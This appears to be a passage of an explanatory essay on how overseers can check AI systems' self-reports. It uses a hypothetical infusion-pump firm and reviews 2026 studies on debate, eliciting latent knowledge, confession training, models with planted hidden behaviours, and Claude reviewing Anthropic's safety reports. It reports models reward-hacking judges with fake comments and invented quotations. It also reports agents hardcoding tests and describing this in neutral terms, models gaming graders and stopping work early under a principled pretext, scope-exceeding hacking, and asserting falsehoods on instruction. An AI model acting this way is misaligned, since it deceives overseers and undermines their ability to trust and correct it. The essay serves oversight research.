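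*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. In one group, each person read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had three turns of up to 100 words each. The share with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, each person questioned a single copy of Claude that argued for one answer, right or wrong. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Because the groups started from different levels, the final gap of about nine points is a fairer measure of the benefit of debate than the 16-point rise.

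Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Group discussion added nothing.

The same debates did not reliably help AI judges:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

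(The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance.)

Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates they had read. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from three companies' models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate but did not help the panels of copies, which is further reason to choose checkers from different model families.

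### Persuasive debaters and persuasive advisers

Persuasive skill can help a judge in a debate because both sides have it. The skill that lets one debater make a weak claim sound strong also lets the other explain what is wrong with it, and if the evidence is available, the side defending the truth has more of it to present. A lone adviser uses that skill to support its own answer, whether or not the answer is true. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% when it judged a lone adviser's case.

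*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identified more precisely when debate helps, using programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was right. Judges who read only the proposer's defence became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. When a critic's argument was added, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference to the judges' overall performance.

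The pairs that improved were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a judge that gained nothing, usually worked through an answer for itself when it had no critic, but with a critic it did so in less than a third of the verdicts the researchers reviewed. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer can test both conditions on designs whose faults she already knows.

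Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so for a single verdict the pump firm could ask another company's model for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate. This finding doesn't show whether longer debates help during training.

### Training models to win

Debate was originally proposed as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Google model as judge. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic gained whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

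The solver trained without a critic soon learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, called problems flawed, and inserted comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7%, against 72.6%) and stayed near that peak. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

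But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words largely solved this, much as short replies removed the AI's advantage over human debaters in the political experiments. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules prevent it. With a 150-word limit, though, the critic may not have room to explain a subtle fault in a pump.

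With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed errors that weren't there, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply brought final accuracy almost back to the level reached with the better judge. A program could check the answers to all these problems. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may be much worse at resisting persuasive arguments when answers can't be checked this way.

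The researchers had told some critics to act as an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and criticising only real flaws, but training overrode this instruction. Those critics became as adversarial and nitpicking as the ones told to make the strongest case against the solver. A critic that gains from finding faults is also an interested party, so the head of safety should test a real pump to confirm any fault it reports before she rejects the design.

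## Can a machine be trained or questioned into reporting its own faults?

Critics and debaters examine the pump's code from outside, and they may miss a fault that the system that wrote it could point out immediately. While working out the alarm's timing, for example, the system may have computed that a kinked tube would go unnoticed for half a minute. Asking the system would take far less work than holding a debate, but it is hard to get an answer that depends on what the system computed rather than on what the head of safety would find believable.

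### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People judge the forecast pictures, and the system searches for actions whose pictures they would like. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

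The predictor can forecast that misleading picture only if its calculations take the tampering into account, so they contain information that the picture doesn't show. To get at this latent knowledge, a developer could add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can supply the right answers for cases of undetectable tampering, so she has to train the reporter on cases that people fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly in the others.

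Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the picture, and gives that as its answer. Call their answers in situation x D(x) and H(x). In every training case, people believe the truth, so

D(x) = H(x)

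and both reporters have the same training error. They differ only when the picture deceives people, and the training data contains no such cases.

Labeling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator answers correctly and is marked wrong on those 100 cases.

In the pump firm's case, a human simulator would write whatever the head of safety would conclude from the test logs. She would learn nothing from its report that she couldn't have worked out from the logs, and if the logs were misleading, the report would confidently repeat her error.

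The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, then offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 full prizes. One idea was to reward a reporter for giving different answers when the same picture could come from different situations, which a human simulator wouldn't do. But a dishonest reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

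A subtler proposal penalised a reporter for abrupt changes in its answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a screen in front of the camera, twice as fast each time, until it goes up between two frames and people watching notice nothing. A direct translator would answer almost identically for that theft and the one before, whereas a human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too.

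These objections are deliberately pessimistic, because Christiano and colleagues counted a method as a failure if they could describe any plausible world in which it would fail, however unlikely. But they also thought it plausible that training on easy questions would work, because the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. Only experiments can show how often real models behave like the direct translator.

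### A separate reward for confessing

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to follow each answer with a *confession*, a separate report on how they had produced it. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which compares several methods of this kind, explains that the reward for an honest confession didn't depend on how well the model had done the task.

This changes the calculation from earlier, in which a false claim of success paid unless the grader caught it often or punished it heavily. Suppose the system has faked the pump's alarm test and the grader has been fooled. With a single report, admitting the fake would cost the system its point. With a separate confession, the system keeps that point whatever it admits. If an honest confession earns another point, and the grader catches a false denial with probability q, then a denial earns on average

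1 − q

which is less than 1 whenever q is above zero. Even a grader who catches one denial in ten makes confession the better choice, and she doesn't need to add a penalty. The advantage is then only a tenth of a point, though, so the training signal would be weak. The system also still earns its point for faking the test. A confession brings the fault to the overseer's attention but doesn't discourage it.

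*Split Personality Training* describes the false-negative rates as low, meaning that the models seldom misbehaved and then failed to confess. Testers can count these failures only when they know about the misbehaviour. A model can't confess to a fault it never noticed, and if the grader makes the same mistake, she will reward a sincere but false "no problems found". The human simulator could also achieve a low rate by admitting every fault a grader could discover and no others.

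Later research has tried to separate confession more completely from the task itself. OpenAI's method trains the same *weights*, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for both, so confession training could in theory make the model worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* trains honest reporting into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model does the task. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the model does the task.

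There is some evidence that honesty learned on easy questions carries over to harder ones. In another 2025 project, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then became more likely to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. The vault's developer was hoping for this kind of transfer, but the testers in that project knew what the models were hiding.

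### Models with a planted secret

To measure whether questioning works, a tester needs models that are known to have faults, which *AuditBench* (2026) provides. Its researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country, may appear only in certain conversations. The researchers then trained the models not to admit the behaviour and questioned them with 50 prompts not used in training.

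Training against confession made the models confess less often. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents confessed more readily than those that had learned it from example conversations. Direct questions are therefore least reliable with a system whose training rewarded denials, and a developer could reward denials by accident if graders prefer reports without problems.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also reports confession rates for 14 models with planted quirks. The rates varied greatly by quirk and by which of three prompts the researchers used. A control model that had learned from a harmless model and had no planted quirk still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession that its goals were to maximise users' engagement and collect their data. The wording of the question largely dictated the details.

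False confessions weaken the earlier argument that an overseer should give great weight to an admission against interest. Suppose one system in ten has a hidden fault, and questioning produces a confession from 60% of faulty systems and 15% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 60 faulty and 135 sound systems would confess. A confession should raise the overseer's estimated chance of a fault from 10% to about 31%, and a denial should lower it to about 5%.

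A confession is much more useful if a technician can test it. If the system reports that the alarm stays silent below a certain flow rate, the technician can set the flow below that rate and listen. A confession that the system "prioritises throughput over patients" doesn't describe a specific fault to check.

### Claude's flags on its own conversations

Anthropic already uses a form of self-report on a large scale. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model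 has just processed the conversation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, users don't see the assessment and it doesn't block anything.

Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5's flags with those of a stronger but more expensive classifier. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier classed as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Claude was therefore 78 times as likely to flag a conversation that the classifier flagged as one that it didn't. This likelihood ratio is far higher than any in the pump examples.

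Most flags could still be false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations, Claude would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 7% of the flags would be correct. The priority score is therefore important, because reviewers can use it to decide where to start.

The comparison also leaves out harm that both Claude and the classifier missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. They expect it to improve as the models do, because the model that had the conversation makes the assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around the safeguards.

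These results are encouraging, but Claude is mostly judging what users asked for. It has less reason to hide a stranger's request for help with a cyberattack than an alarm test that it faked itself. When Claude has gone along with a harmful request, however, flagging the conversation also exposes its own lapse. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own risky actions far too leniently when they rated them in the same conversation, as happens in self-assessment. Before using the method on a model's own work, an overseer would need to know how often Claude flags conversations in which it helped with a harmful request.

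### Does the model have the facts?

Rewards for honesty can only bring out what the model is able to report. When a model breaks rules deliberately, it usually has the information it needs to report doing so. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks where a test contradicted the specification. Two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in its written reasoning in 454 of them (97%). In about a third, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in about a third it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

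The agents' reports to the user then varied widely between models. Many disclosed what they had done only partly and in neutral language, for example by calling the special case they had added a "compatibility value" without saying that it broke the specification. If the pump's report mentions a compatibility value for low flow rates, the head of safety should ask whether the system changed the alarm's threshold to pass one test.

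Models are much less accurate about their own habits. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and then checked the predictions. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. When the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Yet when shown the altered problem, both models predicted that the change wouldn't affect their answer.

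In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use one of a list of standard functions. Its explanation was sensible, since it described the usual way to solve the problem, but the model used one of those functions in only one of five attempts.

High scores on such predictions can be misleading. If an edit changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting "no change". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the score a model could get by using only how often each outcome occurs. Current models beat this baseline, but their skill is limited and doesn't simply rise with general ability. Training improved it in three families of open models. A model could make many of the same predictions from general knowledge of how language models behave, and the improvement doesn't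 seem to come consistently from special access to the model's own workings.

#### Right for the right reason

A self-report can match a model's behaviour by coincidence. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore separate two properties. A report is *faithful* if it is accurate, and *grounded* if the process it describes caused the report. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports with both properties.

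To study this, they gave language models preferences that the models couldn't guess. Each model learned to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for instance, chooses between washing machines by noise, price and three other attributes. Each attribute i has a hidden weight pᵢ, and a machine's score is

U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅

where zᵢ runs from 0 at the bottom of that attribute's range to 1 at the top. If noise has a weight of −3 and price −1, and the other attributes are equal, a silent, expensive machine scores −1 and a noisy, cheap one −3, so Gregor takes the silent one. The model saw only the correct choices in training, never the weights. Afterwards, the researchers worked out from its choices which weights it was using, and asked it in a separate conversation to state them.

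Partway through training, a model with 32 billion parameters chose well. The weights it used had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. More of the same training raised these correlations to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to describe itself. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose just as well but didn't learn to report the weights they used.

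A system can therefore apply a rule skilfully but describe it wrongly, even when it has no incentive to mislead. If it has learned from thousands of examples when to sound a pump's alarm, its written account of the rule may be a plausible guess.

The researchers then looked for signs of grounding inside the models. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and the learned preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the faithful version than in the unfaithful one, perhaps where the parts of the model that put things into words could use them. The team also measured how much each learned component contributed to choosing and to reporting. Across 32 pairs of models, the average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones.

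This test doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it would be useful when a design is too complex to follow. Atkinson and colleagues present it as a proof of concept in a narrow setting, and an overseer would need access to the model's weights to use it. None of their models was trying to deceive. A deceptive model would also have to use the truth to avoid telling it, so its choices and its reports might look just as similar internally.

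### Reports that follow the wording

A grounded report should stay the same when only irrelevant words change. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested this on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. The model had to rate its state with every action, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

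The models could also use a second tool, which was described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline. It had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their distress ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. In a typical case, Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in all four models.

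Most of the effect came from the tool's description. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's response neutral, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. He also told the models that the soothing language was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. The effect persisted in two of the four models.

The result doesn't depend on whether the models feel anything. Their ratings may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately tracked some internal state that the description had changed. Either way, the ratings improved when the task hadn't. These were year-old models rating their own state, which is different from reporting whether an alarm sounded. But a statement like "I am confident that this pump is safe" is closer to such a rating than to a test result. A system might express more confidence after running a tool called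 "full safety validation" than after running the same checks under the name "script 4".

The pump firm can easily test for this by having the system write its report twice from identical results, with only the names and descriptions of the tools changed. If the stated confidence differs between the two reports, the head of safety should ignore it and use the counts of passes and failures.

### Checking the words against the activity inside

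*Interpretability* research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, might provide a way to check self-reports without relying on the model's words. One simple tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to detect one fact from the numbers inside a model. Suppose researchers record a model's internal activity during many alarm tests, half of which failed, and a probe learns to tell the failures apart. If the probe then signals "failed" while the model is writing "passed", the overseer has good reason to look at the test herself.

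A probe's signal shows that the model contains information about the failure, but not that the model used that information when it wrote the report. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers must consider what they can legitimately conclude from the presence of information in a network. They think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures, including deception that ordinary tests miss. They also warn that the research itself could create false confidence if the understanding it produces is partial or incorrect.

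However, an overseer may not need a full explanation of the model. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, in which researchers seek a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, in which they seek safety measures they can test on stand-in tasks. The pragmatic kind could be enough for the head of safety, who doesn't have to know how the system designs alarms if a tool can show her that the system detected a failed test. Some methods in the survey describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language, which she could read herself.

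The vault problem also applies to tools that turn a model's internal activity into sentences, because those sentences are reports too. If people train or select such a tool by how reasonable its descriptions seem, they may end up with one that describes what they expect to find. Models with planted behaviours, such as those in *AuditBench*, partly solve this, because researchers can check whether the tool finds what they planted. The tool may still miss a fault that arose in some other way.

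For now, overseers get much of their evidence about what a model noticed from its chain of thought. In the study of cheating agents, the judges could tell that the agents had recognised the conflict because the agents wrote it down. But Szeider cites earlier studies showing that written reasoning can differ from the calculation that produces a model's answer.

A system that can work out the pump's alarm timing without writing anything down may notice a problem and leave no record of it, even if the firm keeps every log. The firm therefore has a safety reason to prefer a system that writes out its work over one of similar ability that doesn't.

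## What happened when Claude reviewed Anthropic's safety assessments?

An AI system is better placed to check a document against a company's files than to answer questions about its own reasoning, because it can read the document and the files but may have nothing reliable to consult about its reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude models check two of its safety documents in this way, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and a risk report in August. Both reviewers belonged to the same family as the models being assessed, and the August reviewer was one of those models.

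### Mythos Preview reads the Opus 4.8 draft

The reviewer in May was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to many of the company's Slack channels, where most of the staff's discussion of the assessment took place. It could also use helper agents to investigate particular points.

Anthropic published the prompt, in which it asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with the internal discussions and judge whether the draft misrepresented anything material, left out important concerns or fell short in some other important way. Anthropic wrote that it would generally prefer to be as transparent as it could without publishing competitively sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, or claims it couldn't stand behind. It also asked for a short opinion that it could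 publish under the same limits.

Mythos Preview called the draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary" and reported no false statements and no evidence of bad-faith omission. It noted that the draft prominently disclosed the trend that had worried staff most, which was Opus 4.8's speculation about graders. It also named three gaps:

1. Anthropic had concluded that this speculation didn't affect the model's outward behaviour. Mythos Preview wanted a clearer acknowledgement that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, which is much the same habit as reward-seeking.
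2. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a principled limitation. Staff had discussed the pattern a good deal, and there was reportedly evidence from the model's internal activity that it was aware of taking a shortcut. Mythos Preview thought the draft should connect the behaviour to that evidence more explicitly.
3. One claim concerned transcripts from late in training. Mythos Preview advised the authors to confirm that someone had checked the version Anthropic was going to release, across the relevant kinds of task.

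The third point is the same problem the pump firm had when its test ran on Tuesday's code. The first is more serious. In about one in a thousand training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. If no test specifically measures training-gaming, good results are weak evidence that the habit is harmless. Mythos Preview could point out that this test was missing, without being able to supply its result.

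Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming. It published the card without them and wrote in the card's summary that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior". The published list of complaints from early users includes the model's stopping early and its habit of telling people to go to bed, but not the evidence from inside the model.

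#### The review that nearly repeated itself

Anthropic evidently ran the review more than once. When not told otherwise, Claude found information about its review of the previous system card, for Opus 4.7, and wrote a very similar review instead of starting from scratch. Anthropic therefore added a note asking Claude not to read or rely on discussion of earlier reviews, and told it which places to be careful about.

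A near-copy of the previous review might have reached the right verdict, but it would have provided almost no evidence for it. If reviewers repeat their previous opinion whatever the new draft contains, the likelihood ratio of that opinion is close to 1. Similarly, an inspector who copies last year's certificate for the infusion pump provides almost no evidence that the pump is safe, even if it is.

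The remedy was only to ask Mythos Preview not to look at the earlier reviews. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated researchers, the operating system blocked the agents from the hidden test data. Anthropic could have blocked Mythos Preview from the earlier reviews in the same way, which would have given readers less reason to wonder whether it had looked at them.

### Mythos 5 reads the August risk report

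Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the dangers from all the company's models together, whereas a system card describes a new model. The report runs to 186 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Claude's review appears near the end of the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The reviewer was Mythos 5, which is one of the two models that chapter mainly deals with, along with an unreleased model called Model 2.

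The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the review. Mythos 5 had access to Anthropic's internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew, and Mythos 5 took 24 minutes to answer.

Mythos 5 began its review by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." Mythos Preview's published review in May contained no such statement. The conflict was closer than that sentence suggests, because Mythos 5 was judging an account of its own safety. Disclosing a conflict is good practice, but it doesn't remove the bias, and a biased reviewer could write the same sentence.

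Mythos 5 described the section as candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms. It wrote that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also pointed out that a mechanism the assessment relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model may do well on a leaked test because it has seen the test before, which makes a good score less reliable.

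The third criticism was about an incident that Anthropic had redacted completely. Mythos 5 judged the incident one of the most informative about the models' alignment and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence." It argued that Anthropic could have published an account without the sensitive details.

Mythos 5 also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about the headline result. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the estimate because it was less certain.

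Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It published the report anyway, with the criticisms included.

The complaint about the redacted incident is probably the most useful part of either review, because an outsider with only the public text couldn't have made it. Mowshowitz thought well of the August report "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Mythos 5 had enough access to check that presumption, at least for one chapter, and it found an omission it considered important. Mythos 5 was also criticizing the company that trained it, so the criticism deserves more weight than the praise. But readers don't know what happened in the incident, so they can't judge whether Mythos 5 was right about its importance.

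Ten days before the risk report came out, the UK AI Security Institute published an account of how Mythos 5, the reviewer, had behaved in a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Recklessness in a hacking exercise doesn't imply dishonesty in a review, but Mythos 5 was reviewing a risk rating that Anthropic had raised because of incidents of this kind.

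### METR reads the same chapter

METR, the independent evaluator, published its own review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had far less to read than Mythos 5.

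Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. They made minor changes to wording, clarity and a point of method after Anthropic commented. They expect future reviews to have different terms, because METR agreed to this one before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

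The veto still matters because favourable reviews are weaker evidence when the company can block unfavourable ones, much as published drug trials are weaker evidence when unfavourable trials go unpublished. METR stated that Anthropic redacted nothing from this review, but that doesn't show what would have happened to a harsher one. METR had, however, already published a critical review of Anthropic's February report.

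Mowshowitz writes in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the risk report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Mythos 5 also had reservations but broadly accepted the assessment. The two reviews agree less than this suggests, because the reviewers were answering different questions. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether the chapter matched what the company knew. METR could examine whether the chapter's argument supported its conclusion, but it had only the report, so it couldn't search the company's records for facts that Anthropic had left out.

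METR had much better access when it reviewed a different chapter, on the risk that AI systems will automate research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

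METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI research. Anthropic based that decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so the announcement doesn't prove that METR was right about July.

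Someone comparing documents could easily have missed this disagreement, because Anthropic's draft might have reported the company's own estimate accurately even if that estimate was too low.

Outside criticism also seems to have had more effect on the text than Mythos 5's did. METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research, then an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated. In August, Anthropic printed Mythos 5's first two criticisms but did not address them more fully, for lack of time.

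### Filters that left no record

The August report also contains an example of what a faithful summary can miss. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, programs that monitor conversations with its models and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers.

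About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these users, often without screening that could have stopped even an attacker with basic technical training. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the conversations never reached the company's review systems.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The result is reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed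 little, but the review was another check by a model from the same family.

Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was still open. The company now writes that the report didn't consider the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since corrected its rating of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

If staff didn't yet know about the gap, a Claude model reviewing the February draft with access to every internal discussion would have found no discussion of the gap and couldn't have checked the draft against the missing logs. The model could have correctly called the draft candid and faithful even though the rating was wrong.

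The same limit applies to the pump. Say the head of safety thinks there is an 80% chance that the safety file matches the engineers' records and, independently, a 70% chance that the records are right. The chance that both hold is

0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

If an AI reviewer compares the file with the records and finds that they match, the first figure might rise to 99% and the result to 69%. Comparing documents can't raise the result above 70%, however careful the reviewer is. To raise it further, someone has to test the records, for example by clamping the tube on a real pump.

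Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents had a similar problem. In July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these were the only ones. There had been a fourth, in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR.

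Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, and Anthropic obtained it because it had found a gap in its records while preparing them for an outsider. In April, an outside tip had also alerted Anthropic to contractors who were using its models without permission through a stolen access key. Mythos Preview was available through that key for about two weeks, without the biological filters.

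### Who controlled the reviews

Anthropic trained both Claude reviewers, chose them, wrote the questions, decided which records they could open and published the results. Each of these steps could bias a review even if nobody asked for a favourable verdict. A company could pick its most agreeable model, leave out the channel where the worst arguments took place, or run the review ten times and publish the mildest version.

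There is no sign that Anthropic did any of this, and some of its choices suggest it didn't. It printed the May prompt, admitted that Claude had nearly copied an earlier review, and published criticisms that made its documents look worse. But it hasn't given readers a full count of attempts, which they would need to rule out selection.

The wording of the prompt may matter more with some later models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When the system's operator instructed it to assert something it knew was false, it more often complied if it judged the harm to be small. If a model with this weakness is used as a reviewer, outsiders need to be able to read its prompt.

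Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. When the August report appeared, The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one.

### Reviews as routine

The practice continued in September, when the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included a separate section for Claude's review of the alignment assessment. As these reviews accumulate, a new reviewer has more earlier opinions to copy, so the instruction Anthropic added in May becomes more important.

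Safety assessments can also repeat earlier claims. In November, Anthropic presented its alignment argument for Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes to its earlier case. Mowshowitz likes this format but fears that it will let old arguments persist after they stop being credible, because each new model weakens them only a little. METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of the model, but part of its report repeated Anthropic's own account of how well the model did on research tasks.

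## What can an overseer do when no outside body can check?

Anthropic could ask METR for a second opinion on its risk report. The head of safety at the pump firm may have nobody to ask, because the design is a trade secret or nobody outside the firm understands it well enough. She still has some hours of her own, the logs, a real pump on a test bench, and the power to refuse approval.

### Checking a random sample

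Suppose the AI system's report on the pump makes 300 separate claims, such as "the alarm sounds within two seconds of a blockage". She can't check them all, so she draws some at random and checks those thoroughly. If 5% of the claims are false, the chance that n checks include at least one false claim is about

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 59. This is the rule of three again, applied to claims instead of infusions. If all 59 claims hold up, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims in the report are false.

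A random sample lets her estimate how reliable the whole report is with few checks, but it will probably miss one particular lie. If the only false claim is the one about kinked tubes, 59 checks out of 300 have about a 20% chance of including it. She should therefore check every claim that could kill a patient if false, and sample the rest. The figure of 59 also depends on her recognising every false claim she checks. If she recognises only 60% of them, she needs 99 checks.

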